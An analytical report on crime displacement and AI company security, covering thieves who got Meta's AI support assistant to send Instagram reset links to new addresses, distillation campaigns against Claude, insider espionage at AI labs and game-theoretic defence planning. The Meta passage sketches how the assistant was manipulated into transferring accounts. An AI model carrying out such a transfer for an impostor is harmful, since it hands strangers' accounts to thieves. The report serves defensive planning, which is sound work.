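These numbers are invented, but they show why a machine that is no worse than a person on average can still lose far more accounts.

An automated system is easier to fix than a help desk, because one repair protects everyone. Meta could cancel all outstanding reset links at once, while a company with a careless help desk has to retrain every worker, and some may forget the training. The damage therefore depends on how soon someone notices the fault. A support worker who had handled 50 requests in one morning to attach new email addresses to other people's valuable accounts might have noticed the pattern and told a colleague.

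Meta had automated systems for finding stolen accounts. Its March announcement described one that had stopped a takeover in testing by detecting a login from a new location, a changed password and edits to the profile. The thieves' VPN would have hidden the new location, leaving only the password change and profile edits, which also appear when a real owner recovers an account.

404 Media reported that users whose accounts had been stolen could not escalate their problem to a human. But Instagram's human support was already poor before the assistant was introduced. A security blog quoted by Krebs on Security said that recovering a valuable account could take weeks. That delay hurt owners, but it presumably hindered thieves too.

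### Did the thieves change their method?

Thieves have traded in short Instagram usernames, such as common first names, for years. The Next Web lists the older methods of stealing them: tricking owners into giving up their passwords, breaking into their email, or bribing phone company staff to move their numbers to the thief's SIM card. Some thieves also paid people inside Meta. In 2022 it emerged that the company had fired or disciplined more than two dozen workers for hijacking accounts, some of whom had used an internal recovery tool called Oops. Engadget's *Meta reportedly fired staff for hijacking Facebook and Instagram accounts* says that some took thousands of dollars in bribes and that the offenders included contracted security guards.

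So at least some of the people who wanted these accounts had already used Meta's recovery system by paying staff who could operate it. The assistant offered much the same power for free, which probably made more accounts worth stealing. A thief who only has to send a message, rather than pay a $3,000 bribe, can profit from a username worth $20. The hackers who posted the video claimed that the usernames they had taken were worth more than half a million dollars in total.

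The case therefore meets the first criterion for displacement, since the thieves had the same goal as before. It fits the second criterion, that the move followed a hardening, less well because nobody had blocked the old methods in spring 2026. The thieves appear to have moved because something better had become available, as MiniMax did when it redirected its traffic to a new Claude model.

The closest example of a hardened target is Meta's statement in December 2025 that new account hacks had fallen by more than 30% worldwide in a year, which it credited to better security. Thieves stopped by that security would have had a reason to look for another route. But the figure covers accounts of every kind, and it may partly reflect a high starting point. *41 State Attorneys General tell Meta to do better* (Dissent, 2024) quotes a letter complaining of a "dramatic increase" in takeovers and lockouts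 on Facebook and Instagram.

The new opening also attracted different attackers. Pro-Iranian hackers defaced the account of the most senior enlisted member of the US Space Force, apparently for publicity rather than to resell it. They also defaced the Obama White House's old account, though Meta disputes that they used the assistant to get in. Once the instructions were circulating on Telegram, anybody could follow them.

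A daily count of the thefts would help separate existing thieves from newcomers, because a steady number from mid-April would suggest a small group that kept the method to itself, while a surge in the last weekend of May would suggest a crowd copying the video. Meta has not published one. Tangermann reported that Telegram messages seen by 404 Media suggested hackers had known of the method for months. The assistant, however, had been widely available for only about ten weeks. Most likely, existing thieves found the method first and others joined later, in which case little of the theft was displacement.

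### Hunting the pilots

Shooting down an uncrewed aircraft kills nobody on board, and a pilot who loses a small drone can soon launch another. A Ukrainian operator quoted in Semafor's *Russian unit targets Ukraine drone pilots* (2025) said that drones are easy to replace and pilots are not. To see how much this matters, suppose that a pilot flies ten drones a day and that it takes 30 days to train and deploy a replacement. Destroying a drone prevents one flight, but killing the pilot prevents 300:

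10 × 30 = 300

With numbers anything like these, an army should put far more effort into finding a pilot than into shooting down a drone.

Russia's defence minister set up the Rubicon Center in August 2024 to combine research, training and combat with uncrewed systems in one organisation. According to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Inside Rubicon* (2026), its combat detachments typically attack drone teams and supply lines well behind the front. A detachment has reconnaissance drones to find targets, small quadcopters and fixed-wing drones to strike them, and teams that search for radio signals. Rubicon has grown quickly. It pays much better than ordinary units and may take drone teams from them.

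| | Spring 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | About 1,450 | About 5,000 |
| Authorised staff | 2,500 | 9,000 |
| Combat formations | 8 detachments | 17 detachments, 2 battalions, 6 companies |
| Authorised size of a standard detachment | 149 | 474 |

Kyiv Independent's *Deadly, elite, and scaling* reports that Rubicon also attacks the equipment that connects pilots to their drones, including antennas and Starlink satellite terminals. Rubicon published videos of 31 strikes in January 2025, 1,016 in June and 2,246 in November. The newspaper could not verify them all, and armies have reasons to exaggerate. Some of the growth must come from Rubicon's expansion, and some may come from its publishing a larger share of its strikes.

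The Foreign Policy Research Institute says that Rubicon played a key role when Russia retook the Ukrainian-held area around Sudzha, in Russia's Kursk region. Ukrainian brigades near Kostyantynivka attributed some Russian advances to Rubicon, because they could not hold positions once they could no longer resupply their infantry and drone crews. But Rubicon had not enabled a Russian breakthrough, and rapid growth has lowered its standards. Attacks on supplies also contributed at least as much to these results as attacks on pilots, so the results don't show what hunting pilots achieves by itself.

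Ukraine rewards its own units for killing Russian drone pilots. BBC's *Kill Russian soldiers, win points* describes a scheme in which units earn points for each soldier killed or piece of equipment destroyed, including 40 for a tank, and can exchange them for drones and other equipment. By August 2025, a tank was worth only eight points and a drone pilot 25, a Ukrainian drone commander told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). The change may partly reflect a lower value placed on tanks. In April 2026, Interfax-Ukraine's *Defense Minister* (2026) reported that killing a pilot earned twice as many points as killing an ordinary infantryman.

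According to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine just doubled rewards for eliminating Russian drone operators*, the Ukrainian defence ministry wants units to kill operators before they launch their drones and is forming specialised units to find them. Both armies have therefore concluded that operators are the weakest part of an enemy's drone force.

This looks like displacement in that each army still wants to stop the other's drones but has turned to attacking the people on the ground because shooting down drones achieves too little. The displacement is only partial, since Rubicon also specialises in shooting down the heavy bomber drones that Ukraine flies at night. Its size is unknown because the video counts mix pilots with vehicles, antennas and drones, and the points show what commanders want their units to attack but not how often they succeed.

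Growth in the number of drone crews could also explain some of the deaths among pilots. Russia's Unmanned Systems Forces had about 87,000 personnel at the end of 2025 and planned to have 165,000 a year later. With more drone crews at the front, more would die even if nobody targeted them specifically.

More autonomy could make the remaining pilots more valuable as targets. If each pilot in the example supervised ten drones at once, for 100 flights a day, killing one would prevent 3,000 flights instead of 300. If the drones needed no pilot at all, an enemy could still attack the people who launch and supply them. It might also attack the drones' communications, unless they could operate without any. These are inferences from what Rubicon attacks now. Better autonomy might also protect crews by letting them stay further from the front.

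### Replacing the cashier's judgement

The British chip and PIN scheme replaced a shop assistant's judgement with an automated check. Before the scheme, assistants were supposed to compare the customer's signature with the one on the card, but an assistant with a long queue might accept a poor imitation. A card terminal accepts only the correct PIN, however charming or insistent the customer is. This helps to explain why losses in British shops fell so sharply.

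Unlike Meta's assistant, the card terminal performed the check it had taken over. But once shop staff stopped deciding whether a card was genuine, the customer became the easiest person to deceive, as the later passcode scams showed.

Cash machines are a less favourable case in principle. A robber cannot frighten a machine as he could a bank cashier, but it still holds money, so he can try to break it open or rob the staff who refill it or the customers who use it. How far this offsets the benefit of replacing the cashier depends on how much cash the machine holds, how well the bank protects it, and whether bank robbers are willing to learn how to open a safe.

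### When removing the person removes the weakness

These cases suggest first asking what the person had the power to do. Meta's recovery staff could hand an account to somebody else, and the assistant was given the same power. If the system had been able to send reset links only to the address already on the account, a thief would have gained nothing by persuading it to help. Meta says it will add this check before it relaunches the tool.

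However, the stricter rule would shut out genuine owners who have lost access to both their old email address and their password, so Meta would need another way to let them in. It already offers an optional selfie video as proof of identity in some recoveries, but a thief could try to fake one. If a person handles these cases instead, thieves will have a reason to pose as locked-out owners. A company can reduce the weakness this way, but it cannot remove it entirely while it still helps people who have lost every proof of who they are.

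It also matters whether the person was the only check or a second one. Suppose that an AI agent processes payments, that a forged invoice fools it 10% of the time, and that an employee who reviews each payment wrongly approves 20% of the forgeries that get through. If the two make their mistakes independently, a forgery succeeds 2% of the time:

0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02

Without the employee, a forged invoice succeeds 10% of the time, five times as often as when both the employee and the agent check it, even though the employee was worse than the agent at spotting forgeries. Keeping the employee would help less if the same forgeries tended to fool both, or if the employee had stopped reading the invoices because the agent was usually right. If the employee had been the only check, replacing them with the agent would have halved the success rate, from 20% to 10%.

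Automation can also leave fewer people with more power each. If a company replaces 50 support workers with an AI assistant maintained by two engineers who can change its rules, an attacker who bribes one engineer may be able to open every account. A corrupt support worker could open only a few at a time before somebody noticed. Even insiders with much less power than the engineers were useful to the traffickers at the port of Rotterdam. The company has far fewer people to vet and protect, but it has to protect the engineers much better than it protected the support workers.

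## Do attackers turn to staff and buildings when the software is hard to breach?

Attackers can get around almost any software defence by targeting staff and buildings, and they targeted both in 2026. Anthropic reported job applicants with false identities, prosecutors accused an OpenAI engineer of bugging a meeting room, and Iranian drones knocked Amazon data centres offline. But there is hardly any evidence that these attacks happened because software had become harder to breach. Spies recruited insiders long before AI companies had much to steal, and an army at war has reasons to bomb a data centre even if it could hack it.

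### False applicants

An impostor who gets hired receives a laptop, a login and colleagues who answer questions, without having to break into anything. In the documents it filed before listing its shares in November 2026, Anthropic wrote that it had been "targeted by individuals seeking employment under false identities" and expected this to continue (Constantin, 2026, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*). It also warned that competitors and state-backed groups could pressure its existing employees.

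Such a warning is weak evidence of how common the problem is, because companies that sell shares have a legal reason to disclose every risk they can think of. Some of the impostors may also not have been spies. American authorities have accused North Korea of placing remote IT workers at American companies under false names, largely to earn wages for its government. An applicant who wants a salary would apply no matter how good the company's software defences were.

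Constantin also summarises a Financial Times report on how the companies protect themselves. OpenAI has hired from the CIA and keeps some work in closed-off "tented" areas. Anthropic has recruited from intelligence agencies for jobs that involve watching its own staff. Meta's superintelligence laboratory has a building that other employees cannot enter, and even senior vice-presidents need permission to visit. People hired to look for infiltrators will probably find more of them, so any rise in reported cases may partly reflect better detection.

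OpenAI had begun to tighten its controls before DeepSeek released a model in January 2025 that had allegedly learned from ChatGPT's answers, and the work sped up after that release. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025) reported closer vetting of staff and stricter limits on sensitive information. City AM's *OpenAI’s security crackdown signals new AI battle* also reported fingerprint scans and offline research areas. The alleged copying of a hosted model came before this push to control staff and offices, which is the wrong order for displacement from the model to the staff.

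Attackers can also impersonate a company's employees rather than approach them. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *China-linked hackers posed as former US officials, Anthropic employee* that hackers linked to China used these identities to contact policy researchers, then tried to steal access to the researchers' cloud accounts. The hackers probably wanted information about American policy, not a way into Anthropic.

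### The recorder in the meeting room

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI found an audio recorder plugged into the back of a television in a conference room that its executives used. The FBI arrested one of the company's engineers nine days later, and prosecutors charged him with using a device to intercept conversations. Prosecutors say a member of the Saudi royal family repeatedly tried to recruit him to an AI venture, according to Associated Press' *Ex-OpenAI worker accused of bugging conference room* (2026). Investigators later found dozens of recordings, some of which may contain trade secrets, and transcripts sorted by date and content, according to Focal News' *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ* (2026).

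No court has convicted him, and the evidence that he was spying for a government is disputed. As of October, prosecutors had not said what the recordings were for. In late November a judge released him on a $1 million bond, saying "There is no spy story that we're talking about right now," according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*. KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* reports that prosecutors then asked the court to jail him again because of his ties to Saudi Arabia.

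Even if the allegations are true, they may not be a case of displacement. Associated Press' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying it had no indication that the employee had improperly accessed or copied model weights, source code or customer data. So nothing suggests that he tried the computers first and failed. A recorder also captures the plans and research ideas that people discuss aloud, which are different from what a break-in yields.

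This could still be called tactical displacement. OpenAI had restricted who could see sensitive material, and an engineer without access to a project's files could still record people talking about it. But this engineer joined in July 2025, after the restrictions were in place, so he may never have had an easier method to give up. Barnes, who counts burglars as displaced if they avoid a neighbourhood after hearing of an arrest there, might count him too. To call it displacement, we would also need to know that he would have read the files if he could.

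### Insiders before chatbots

According to American prosecutors, Linwei Ding, then an engineer at Google, began copying files about the company's AI computing systems in May 2022, six months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. He pasted the material into a notes program on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account, which helped him avoid detection. A jury convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026. Ding chose his method to get past Google's monitoring, but he didn't need to break in because he already had access to the files.

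Saudi Arabia's alleged use of technology workers began even earlier. In 2019, the U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Former Twitter Employees and a Saudi National Charged* announced a case over private information from Twitter users' accounts that had allegedly gone to Saudi officials. A jury found one of the employees guilty of acting as a foreign agent and acquitted him of five fraud charges, according to the department's *United States v. Ahmad Abouammo*. A government that wants data an employee can look up may well choose recruiting the employee as its first option.

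These older cases mean that insider theft at AI companies has a baseline above zero, and the baseline should rise as the companies grow. Suppose that one employee in 2,000 tries to steal secrets in any given year. A laboratory that grows from 1,000 to 6,000 people should expect its average to rise from one attempt every two years to three a year:

6,000 ÷ 2,000 = 3

That sixfold increase would involve no displacement at all. More valuable secrets would push the number up further.

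### Robbing people who hold cryptocurrency

Cryptocurrency is a closer parallel, because the software can be very hard to breach while the owner is easy to threaten. Anyone who knows the secret key to a bitcoin account can spend what is in it. Careful owners keep the key on a device that never connects to the internet, which stops nearly all hackers but not a robber who forces the owner to unlock it. In January 2025, kidnappers in France seized David Balland, a co-founder of Ledger, which makes such devices, and cut off one of his fingers while demanding a ransom in cryptocurrency.

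Good software security probably makes violence the main remaining way to steal from an owner who keeps their key offline. But that doesn't mean that frustrated hackers became kidnappers. The two crimes need different skills, and hackers still had plenty to steal. A month after the kidnapping, hackers took about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit.

The price of bitcoin could also increase robberies by itself. In the earlier model, a route is worth p × V − c. Suppose that a robbery succeeds 40% of the time and costs the robber the equivalent of $30,000 in effort and risk. It then pays only if the victim holds more than $75,000:

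30,000 ÷ 0.4 = 75,000

An owner with $50,000 in bitcoin is not worth robbing. If the price doubles, the same owner becomes a target, although no one has improved security. To show displacement, a count of robberies would need to be adjusted for the price and the number of owners. It would also help to compare owners who keep their keys offline with similarly wealthy owners who leave their money on an exchange, where a robber might find it harder to withdraw.

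The parallel with AI companies is also imperfect. A bitcoin owner can often transfer everything alone within minutes, and nobody can reverse the payment. An engineer under threat may not have access to a model's weights, and copying terabytes of data takes time and may set off alarms.

### Drones over the data centres

On 1 March 2026, after American and Israeli strikes on Iran, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and an explosion nearby damaged a third in Bahrain. Amazon divides each region into zones with separate power, cooling and networks, so that the region can keep running if one zone fails. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* reports that the drones disabled two of the three zones in the Emirates. The strikes damaged structures and power supplies, and fire-suppression systems caused water damage. Several large banks,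 two payments companies and the ride-hailing and delivery company Careem reported disruption, and Amazon advised its customers to move their work to other regions.

Iran's Fars news agency said Iran had targeted the Bahrain site to identify the role of such centres in supporting the enemy's military and intelligence activities (Kahn, 2026, *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*). The American military runs some of its work on Amazon's cloud, including some intelligence work with Anthropic's Claude. Amazon declined to comment, and it is not publicly known whether the strikes affected any military work. Fars's explanation was for the Bahrain site, which Amazon says was the only one the drones did not hit directly.

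Two analysts at RUSI, a British defence research institute, thought it highly unlikely that Iran knew whether the sites did military work. In RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, they suggest that Iran wanted to make the Gulf look unsafe for American investment, warn companies that support the American military, and disrupt daily life. They consider these motives plausible, say they could overlap, and do not claim to know which mattered most.

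The way cloud computing works supports their doubts that the purpose was narrowly military. Customers can move their work between data centres, so bombing one building is an unreliable way to stop a particular military program, though it is a much better way to frighten banks and investors.

Kahn notes that data centres have fences, cameras and controlled entrances to stop people on the ground, while their cooling units and generators are exposed to attack from the air. Good security at the gate may have left the air as the easiest route, but Iran had already been firing drones and missiles at other targets in the Gulf, and nothing suggests that it had first tried to get saboteurs or hackers into these buildings. Iran's strikes on Amazon's data centres followed the start of a war, not an improvement in Amazon's security, so they fail the second test for displacement. They probably fail the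 first too, because Iran's goals also seem to have come from the war.

### Instrumental and expressive attackers

Criminologists distinguish instrumental offenders, who commit a crime to get something else, such as money, from expressive offenders, who value the act itself because it vents anger, punishes someone or sends a message. In 1967 the sociologist William Chambliss argued that punishment deters instrumental offenders more easily. A company that wants to copy a model is an instrumental attacker, while someone who smashes a laboratory's windows in protest is an expressive one.

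Many attackers have mixed motives. In November 2026, American prosecutors charged a Russian man with stalking employees of Palantir, a software company whose products Ukraine uses in its war with Russia. The Moscow Times (2026), in *U.S. Indicts Russian National for Stalking Palantir Employees*, quotes prosecutors, who described a state operation to harass the staff because the company had helped Ukraine, which is an expressive motive. But the man allegedly also photographed laptop screens outside cafés near Palantir's offices, which looks like ordinary spying, according to Martin (2026), in *Russian charged with spying on Palantir employees for Moscow*. He also allegedly compiled dossiers on employees and their families, which could serve either purpose, and followed one woman for nearly 30 miles until she found a police car.

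Hardening can affect expressive attackers less, because a failed attack may still give them some of what they want. The model of the attacker's choice can include this with one more term, F, for the value of a failed attempt:

value of a route = p × V + (1 − p) × F − c

Suppose two attackers both value success at 100 and spend 10 on an attack. The instrumental attacker gets nothing from a failure, while the expressive one values it at 60 because it still makes the news. As before, the company hardens the target, which lowers the chance of success from 0.6 to 0.1.

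| Attacker | Value of a failure | Route before | Route after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instrumental | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| Expressive | 60 | 74 | 54 |

The instrumental attacker now does better with the outside option, worth 10, and so stops or moves. The expressive attacker keeps attacking the same target and would give up only if the company raised the cost from 10 to more than 54, for example by making arrest much more likely. The numbers are invented, but failed attacks do sometimes benefit the attacker. RUSI's analysts list depleting the Gulf states' air-defence stockpiles among the aims Iran's strikes served, and shooting down a drone still uses up a missile.

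When expressive attackers do move, their goal determines where they go. People who act out of anger at a particular person or company have few substitutes, which fits the finding that such offenders are less likely to move than those who want money. Attackers who want to send a message can choose from many targets. After the strikes, an Iranian news agency published a list of "legitimate targets" that included offices and infrastructure belonging to Amazon, Google, Microsoft, IBM, Oracle and Nvidia. If Amazon put missile defences around its data centres, an attacker who wanted to hurt American technology companies could hit another company's. Possible targets would also include employees' homes and buildings that have nothing to do with AI.

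An expressive attacker may have no interest in the software. Making Palantir's software harder to hack would not stop someone who wanted to frighten its employees, nor would weaker security necessarily draw them away. By contrast, the terrorists who turned to diplomats outside fortified American embassies had attacked the embassies first.

### How much of this is displacement?

None of these cases passes all three tests. The attacks on cryptocurrency owners come closest, because offline keys close one route to the money and leave the owner as another. But the robbers may never have been hackers, and higher prices could account for much of any rise in attacks. The OpenAI recorder may be a case of tactical displacement by one person, but that depends on allegations that no court has tested and a motive that nobody has established. The false applicants and the Palantir stalker show that attackers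 approach technology companies through their staff, but not that anyone had blocked another route first. The data-centre strikes are not evidence of displacement.

Attackers could also still reach AI companies through software in 2026, as the distillation campaigns and the attacks on suppliers showed. An attacker who can still use a supplier's stolen password has little reason to try to get an accomplice hired. So the small number of clear cases of attackers turning to staff may mean only that the software is not yet hard enough to breach.

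A government that wants a leading model's weights, cannot reach them through the network and could pay insiders would have the best reason of any attacker to switch, as the traffickers at Rotterdam seem to have done. But a rich government can try hackers and insiders at the same time. In that case, better software security would make its insiders more important, but no switch would be visible.

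## How should security planning allow for displacement?

A company should judge a planned defence by the best route it leaves open to attackers as well as by the route it blocks. Most of the theory on how to do this comes from counter-terrorism, because attackers can often see how governments protect sites before choosing which one to attack. Its relevance to AI companies is an inference.

### Dividing protection when the attacker looks first

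*Choosing What to Protect* (Bier, Oliveros and Samuelson, 2007) and *Defending against Terrorist Attacks with Limited Resources* (Powell, 2007) treat the problem as a game in which the defender divides its protection among several sites and the attacker then chooses where to strike.

Suppose an attacker has three routes into an AI company. Tricking the chatbot has a 0.5 chance of success, stealing an account 0.3 and bribing an employee 0.2. A successful attack by any route does 100 units of damage, and each unit of effort the company puts into protecting a route lowers that route's chance of success by 0.1. With no protection, the attacker tries to trick the chatbot, and the expected loss is 50.

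The company has four units to spend. If it spends them all on the chatbot, the chance of tricking the chatbot falls to 0.1, but the attacker steals an account instead and the expected loss is 30. If it spends three on the chatbot and one on accounts, the attacker's chance of success is 0.2 on every route and the expected loss is 20. A team that watched only the chatbot would prefer the worse plan, because it would report that the expected loss through the chatbot had fallen from 50 to 10.

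The table shows the best the company can do with different budgets.

| Units | Chatbot, accounts, staff | Chances left | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 50 |
| 2 | 2, 0, 0 | 0.3, 0.3, 0.2 | 30 |
| 3 | 2, 1, 0 | 0.3, 0.2, 0.2 | 30 |
| 4 | 3, 1, 0 | 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 20 |
| 6 | 4, 2, 0 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 | 20 |
| 7 | 4, 2, 1 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 10 |

The third unit brings no benefit until the fourth is added, because two routes are equally good for the attacker at that point and both have to be made worse. A manager who assessed each purchase separately might cancel the third unit as useless and never buy the fourth.

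Powell also considers defences that protect every site at once, such as intelligence work. Suppose two of the company's four units could pay for a team that stops half of all attacks that would otherwise succeed, whatever the route. The company would spend the other two units on the chatbot, so without the team's effect, attacks on the three routes would have success chances of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2. The team halves these chances, which brings the expected loss to 15, lower than the company could achieve by dividing all four units among the separate routes. If the team stopped only a third of attacks, the loss would be 20 and the company would gain nothing from it.

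Governments have not always planned for displacement. In *Defending Against Strategic Terrorists Over the Long Run* (2006), Powell argued that the US Department of Homeland Security's approach to risk did not treat terrorists as fully strategic, which could lead it to misallocate resources significantly.

### Can a target be too secure?

In the model of Bier and colleagues, the defender sometimes prefers to leave a site more vulnerable even if better protection would cost nothing, because protecting a site of little value can push the attacker towards a more valuable one.

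Suppose tricking a chatbot does 20 units of harm and succeeds half the time, while stealing the model's weights does 100 units of harm and succeeds 15% of the time. The attacker values the weights three times as much as a successful trick. Tricking the chatbot is then worth 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 to the attacker and stealing the weights is worth 0.15 × 3 = 0.45, so the attacker tricks the chatbot and the company's expected harm is 10. If the company cuts the chance of a successful trick to 0.1, the attacker tries to steal the weights instead and the expected harm rises to 15.

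Protecting the weights before hardening the chatbot is better than leaving the chatbot easy to trick. If the company halves the chance of theft to 0.075 and then cuts the chance of tricking the chatbot to 0.1, the attacker still goes for the weights, but the expected loss is 7.5. Hardening the chatbot first would push attackers towards the company's most valuable asset while it was still poorly protected.

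The example exaggerates the danger. It assumes that the attacker will always attack something, whereas many would stop. It also assumes that the attacker can steal weights, which few people who trick chatbots can do.

An earlier report also called *Choosing What to Protect* (Bier, 2005) concludes from the same reasoning that occasional small attacks could be a sign of a successful defence. An AI company that sees some feeble misuse of its weakest model should therefore check what the same people would do if it cut off their access.

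### How many attackers would really move?

The three-route example assumed that the attacker always finds the best route, but many attackers don't look that hard. Most earlier models had assumed fully rational attackers, so *Hybrid defensive resource allocations in the face of partially strategic attackers* (Shan and Zhuang, 2013) models a government facing attackers who are only partly strategic.

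The same four units show how much this matters. Suppose that a share s of attackers choose the best route and the rest keep trying the chatbot whatever happens. If the company spends everything on the chatbot, the first group causes an expected loss of 30 and the second a loss of 10:

expected loss = 30s + 10(1 − s) = 10 + 20s

Splitting the units three and one gives a loss of 20 whatever s is, so the split is better than concentrating on the chatbot only if more than half the attackers would move. If some of those who stay with the chatbot would give up, the case for concentrating on it is even stronger.

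A company whose misusers are mostly casual could reasonably put nearly all its defensive effort into the route they use. The Chinese laboratories that distilled Claude switched accounts and models within days, so a company defending against them should assume that s is close to 1. A company may face both groups and need a separate plan for each.

Even a strategic attacker may not go where the defender expects. *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) criticises the common practice of estimating the chance of each attack and defending against the most likely one. In its example, attack A has a 30% chance of success and attack B has 60%. A successful attack kills a million people. The defender can protect heavily against one attack, which cuts its death toll to 100,000, or lightly against both, which cuts the toll of either to 200,000. An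 attacker with no further information would choose B, so the obvious plan is to defend heavily against B.

Now suppose that the attacker can find out in advance whether B will work. There is a 60% chance that it will, and the attacker uses it. Otherwise the attacker falls back on A, which succeeds 30% of the time. The expected number of lives saved by each plan is then:

defend B heavily: 0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000

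defend both lightly: 0.6 × 800,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000 = 576,000

Light protection against both attacks is better because the attacker sometimes learns something that makes the unlikely route attractive. This applies strongly to hosted models, where attackers can test a trick with very little effort. One Chinese laboratory tested more than 12,000 requests to find the few that worked. Bribing an engineer is much harder to rehearse.

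Attackers can also respond to stronger defence by trying harder at the same target, which isn't displacement. *Balancing Terrorism and Natural Disasters* models an attacker who chooses how much effort to make, and finds that more defence can raise or lower that effort. A planner who expects every blocked attacker to leave would be unprepared for one who tries harder.

### Visible and hidden protection

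LoJack is a hidden radio transmitter that lets police track a stolen car. Nothing on the outside shows that a car has one, so thieves don't know to avoid it. Ian Ayres and Steven Levitt studied its effect on everyone else in *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution*. They reasoned that visible precautions such as deadbolts may shift crime to people without them, while hidden ones may protect everyone because criminals cannot tell who has them.

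Car theft fell sharply in central cities after LoJack arrived, and more modestly in the rest of each state. NBER's *Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area* reports falls of 50% in Boston, 35% in Newark and almost 20% in Los Angeles and Long Beach. These are simple changes over time, so some of the decline may have had other causes. Rates of other crimes did not change much, which suggests that few car thieves switched to other crimes.

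The study also found that leaving hidden protection to individuals meant too few people bought a LoJack, because most of the benefit went to neighbours who had paid nothing. In high-crime areas, an additional LoJack brought society about 15 times what it cost, but the buyer received less than a tenth of that benefit.

Random, secret checks could have a similar effect for an AI company. Suppose that it can afford to examine 5% of accounts closely. If abusers can tell which accounts those are, they will use others and the checks will catch nobody. If they cannot tell, someone who runs many accounts is in trouble. The producer of fake news in Bangladesh who rotated through 29 Claude accounts would have had about a 77% chance of having at least one examined:

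1 − 0.95²⁹ = 0.77

Running more accounts would add to an attacker's risk, since investigators who examine one account may find the others. The company should still announce that the checks exist, because they can't deter attackers who don't know about them.

In the model of Bier and colleagues, by contrast, the defender does better by announcing its defences than by keeping them secret. A public defence can steer the attacker towards a less damaging target or persuade them to give up. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because LoJack's existence was public and only its location was hidden. Bier also accepts that secrecy can help when a defence comes in units that cannot be divided. For example, American air marshals cannot be on every flight, so it makes sense to hide which flights they are on.

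Bier mentions other exceptions. If attackers don't know where the valuable things are, heavy protection gives them a clue. Honeypots can exploit the same uncertainty by looking valuable when they aren't. Some hackers also enjoy breaking into well-defended systems, and publicity about a chatbot's strong safeguards could attract people who trick models for fun.

When a defender knows that one site is especially weak, spending more there reduces the damage from an attack but may also reveal the weakness. *Allocating Defensive Resources with Private Information about Vulnerability* (Powell, 2007) finds that secrecy often matters more. For example, if an AI company suddenly advertises for a dozen specialists in securing one kind of server, attackers may conclude that those servers are vulnerable. One solution is to keep visible spending uniform and do the extra work on weak points quietly.

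### Protecting one company or all of them

When organizations protect themselves separately, each has a reason to push attackers on to the others. Suppose an attacker will target one of two similar AI companies, choosing the easier target or tossing a coin if they are equally easy. Each company loses 100 if an attack on it succeeds, and an attack on either has a 0.5 chance of success. Their combined expected loss is 50, or 25 each. Either company can spend 15 to cut the chance that an attack on it succeeds to 0.3.

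| | Cost to company A | Cost to company B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither spends | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| Only A spends | 15 | 50 | 65 |
| Both spend | 30 | 30 | 60 |

Each company saves money by spending on defence, whatever the other does, so both spend and both end up worse off than if neither had. Bier calls this kind of situation a "security race". A shared defence that cost 15 in total and protected both would bring their combined cost to 30 + 15 = 45, the best result available. Sharing a defence is therefore most valuable when separate defences would only move the attack to another target.

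Lee (2013), in *Defending Multiple Terrorist Targets*, reaches a similar result for any number of identical targets. Each tries to be slightly better protected than the weakest, and together they overspend. If they coordinated, they would all choose the same level of protection, since an attacker looks for the weakest target and extra protection elsewhere is wasted. Lee suggests a contract under which the targets share any victim's losses. The contract is hard to apply fully because members must verify who the victim was, which may be impossible after a failed attack.

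Unlike the targets in these models, AI companies do not always bear most of the harm when an attack succeeds. A developer loses a great deal when somebody steals its model's weights, so developers might plausibly compete to be harder to rob. But when somebody uses a chatbot to write scam e-mails, most of the harm falls on strangers. Companies therefore have less reason to overspend on preventing misuse and may well spend too little. Bier notes a similar problem in security against computer viruses, where protecting one computer also protects others and some owners rely on their neighbours' efforts.

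In either case, the companies gain from sharing what they know about attackers. A tip like the one OpenAI gave Anthropic about repeat offenders makes it harder for a banned user to start again elsewhere, but it doesn't stop people who run open-weight models on their own machines.

The race can also happen inside a single organisation. Bier points out that even a national government may behave like several separate defenders, with each agency counting only the costs and benefits in its own area. AI companies usually have separate teams for model misuse, network security and buildings. If the misuse team's bonus depends on cutting chatbot incidents, it has no reason to care whether they reappear in the security team's log. One person or committee should see all three teams' logs and control at least part of their budgets.

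### A planning procedure

A company could begin with attackers' goals, because the goal determines which routes are substitutes for each other. RAND's list of 38 ways to reach model weights would be a useful starting point for planning against an attacker who wants the weights. The list of routes for a fraudster is much shorter, and most of those routes lie outside the company.

For each goal, the company would estimate the value of every route before and after the planned defence, using the earlier formula p × V − c. In an example with invented numbers, a rival laboratory wants to copy a model and values success at 100. It could instead spend its money on training a model without copying, which is worth 30 to it.

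| Option | Now | After better detection of fake accounts | After also pursuing resellers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distil through fake accounts | 70 | 20 | 20 |
| Buy customers' conversations from resellers | 35 | 35 | 25 |
| Steal the weights | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Train without copying | 30 | 30 | 30 |

Better detection alone would lead the laboratory to switch to the resellers, where its margin would be only 5. If lawsuits or investigations then raised the cost of buying conversations by 10, it would stop. A second defence can therefore determine whether an attacker stops, even if it is much cheaper than the first.

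The company's estimates will be wrong, so it should check whether its plan still works under several, including different guesses about the attacker's motives. In this example, buying conversations has a 0.5 chance of success and costs the laboratory 25 once the company pursues resellers. If the laboratory valued success at 150 instead of 100, buying would be worth 50 to it and it would carry on.

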